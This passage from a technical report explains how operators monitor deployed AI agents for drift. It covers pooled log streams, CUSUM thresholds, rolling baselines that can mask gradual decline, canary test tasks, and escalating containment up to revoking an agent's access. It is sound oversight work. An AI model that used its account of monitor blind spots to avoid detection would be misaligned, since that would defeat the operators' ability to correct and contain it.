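| One stream per agent | 100 | 1.3 days |
| One stream per agent and tool | 10 | 13 days |

Pooling can hide a decline in one agent, just as it can with tools and conversations. If one of the 200 agents got worse, the overall failure rate would rise only from 10% to 10.05%. Grouping predictions makes sense when they are likely to change together, for example because they depend on the same supplier.

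Splitting the log into separate streams doesn't add false alarms if the operator keeps the same false-alarm rate per prediction, but running several groupings at once does, because the detectors then test each prediction more than once. With three groupings, the operator has to cut the false-alarm rate in each to a third to keep the same total, which adds about 25 predictions to the delay in detecting drift.

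Groupings also help to find the cause. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* uses this idea to distinguish unexpected costs caused by agents, which follow particular agents, from those caused by infrastructure faults, which appear regardless of what the agents do. If 50 agents raise an alarm within an hour and all use the same payment tool, the operator should investigate the tool first, and staff should get one message about it instead of 50 about the agents. The 2026 review lists merging alarms from the same failure as an unsolved problem.

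### When to renew the reference period

An agent's normal behaviour changes for legitimate reasons, such as a new product line, so an old baseline can cause false alarms. AWS warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". It recommends rolling updates to the baseline, weekly for agents under active development and monthly or less often for stable agents.

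Rolling baseline updates can hide the gradual decline that AWS wants to detect. Suppose an agent's failure rate starts at 10% and rises by one percentage point a month. A CUSUM detector with the original baseline starts to accumulate evidence once the rate passes 14.5%, after four and a half months. If the operator updates the baseline every month, that threshold rises with the failure rate, which never passes it. After a year, 22% of the agent's actions fail, but the detector has accumulated no lasting evidence of a decline.

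The operator can avoid this by keeping the original reference period and comparing each proposed replacement with it. At 100 predictions a day, a month contains about 3,000. A rise of one point since the previous month is only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The rise of three points since the original period is about 3.6 standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Someone then has to decide whether the change is acceptable, because the statistics don't show whether the tasks got harder or the agent got worse at them.

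Naveed and colleagues recommend checking new thresholds on a later stretch of data, and checking recalibration against task results or expert judgement. They also suggest examining some cases that raised no alarm, since adjusting a threshold using only past alarms gives no information about what the detector missed. One of the focus groups described a retrained model that had adapted to a temporary event in its training data and did worse once the event was over. A reference period taken during a holiday sale could make a detector less accurate in the same way.

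A planned model upgrade requires a new reference period, which leaves a gap in monitoring. If a company upgrades every two months and needs two to four weeks to establish each baseline, it has no settled baseline for a quarter to half of the year. Running the new model alongside the old one before the switch would shorten the gap, but the company would have to do some of the work twice.

### Fixed test tasks as a diagnostic

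The operator can check whether the agent or its environment has changed by giving the agent the same test tasks at regular intervals. AWS's *Accelerating agentic AI innovation with Unified Operations* recommends these tests, called canary evaluations, to detect the effects of model updates before customers report them.

The tests are most informative in two versions. One uses a sealed copy of the environment, in which the tools and data never change, so a lasting decline must come from the agent. The other uses the live tools, with harmless requests. Together with the log, they narrow down the cause:

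| Surprise in the log | Tests in the sealed copy | Tests with live tools | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | As before | As before | Customers' requests have changed |
| Higher | As before | Worse | A tool or its data has changed |
| Higher | Worse | Worse | The agent has changed |
| As before | Worse | Worse | The agent has changed, but its forecasts have adapted or the log doesn't cover the affected work |

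The agent should also state its forecasts in the tests. If it solves as many tasks as before but its confidence has risen from 80% to 95%, the change is in its forecasts rather than its work.

Chance can mislead the operator here as well. Suppose the agent normally fails 10% of the test tasks and a fault would raise this to 20%. If the operator runs 100 tests after an alarm and blames the agent when 15 or more fail, they will wrongly blame an unchanged agent about 7% of the time and miss a real fault about 8% of the time. A verdict based on only 20 tests would be far less reliable.

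Good test results also don't rule out a problem with the agent. For example, short, fresh test tasks would have missed the Claude Code bug that affected only idle sessions. Test sets need some long and interrupted tasks, and new tasks when the agent's job changes. The operator should run the old and new tasks together for a while, or the effect of changing the tests will look like a change in the agent.

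### Matching the response to the evidence

A cheap response can tolerate many false alarms, but shutting down an agent by mistake may stop a whole business process. The operator can therefore run one detector with several thresholds. For the company with 200 agents, they might look like this:

| Response | One false alarm per | False alarms in the company | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look: software collects the surprising log lines | 1,000 predictions | 20 a day | 0.7 days |
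| Sample: people check more outcomes | 5,000 predictions | 4 a day | 1.0 day |
| Restrict: a human approves large payments | 100,000 predictions | one in 5 days | 1.7 days |
| Stop: the agent loses its access | 10 million predictions | one in 500 days | 2.7 days |

If people normally check only some of an agent's outcomes, checking more of them speeds up the later decisions. After a fall to 80%, it takes about 100 checked outcomes for the CUSUM total to rise from 3.9, the threshold for looking, to 8.4, the threshold for restricting. That takes ten days if people check a tenth of the agent's work, but one day if they check everything once the weaker alarm has sounded.

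AWS sorts its responses by the kind of anomaly. Performance problems lead to an automated investigation, unusual behaviour goes to a human, and signs of a security problem go straight to the people responsible for handling them. Sorting by kind is a sensible addition to surprise thresholds, because a single payment to an unknown account may justify stopping an agent even if the average surprise in its log is normal.

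For serious cases, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends automatic isolation within minutes of detection. The system saves the agent's memory and unfinished operations as evidence, revokes its credentials, and then signals dependent processes to switch to a safe alternative. AWS also recommends requiring several people to approve the agent's return and testing the procedure every quarter. But those minutes start at the alarm, and in the example the evidence for a stop takes 2.7 days to build up, so a faster shutdown procedure would barely shorten the total time.

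An automatic stop also lets an attacker shut the agent down by making enough expected successes fail. Restrictions are less drastic, but they leave the same kind of gap in the log as handing low-confidence refunds to a human. A stopped agent makes no predictions, so the operator can't tell from its log whether a repair has worked. The operator has to check the repair with the fixed test tasks, then return the agent to a small share of its normal work while people check every outcome.
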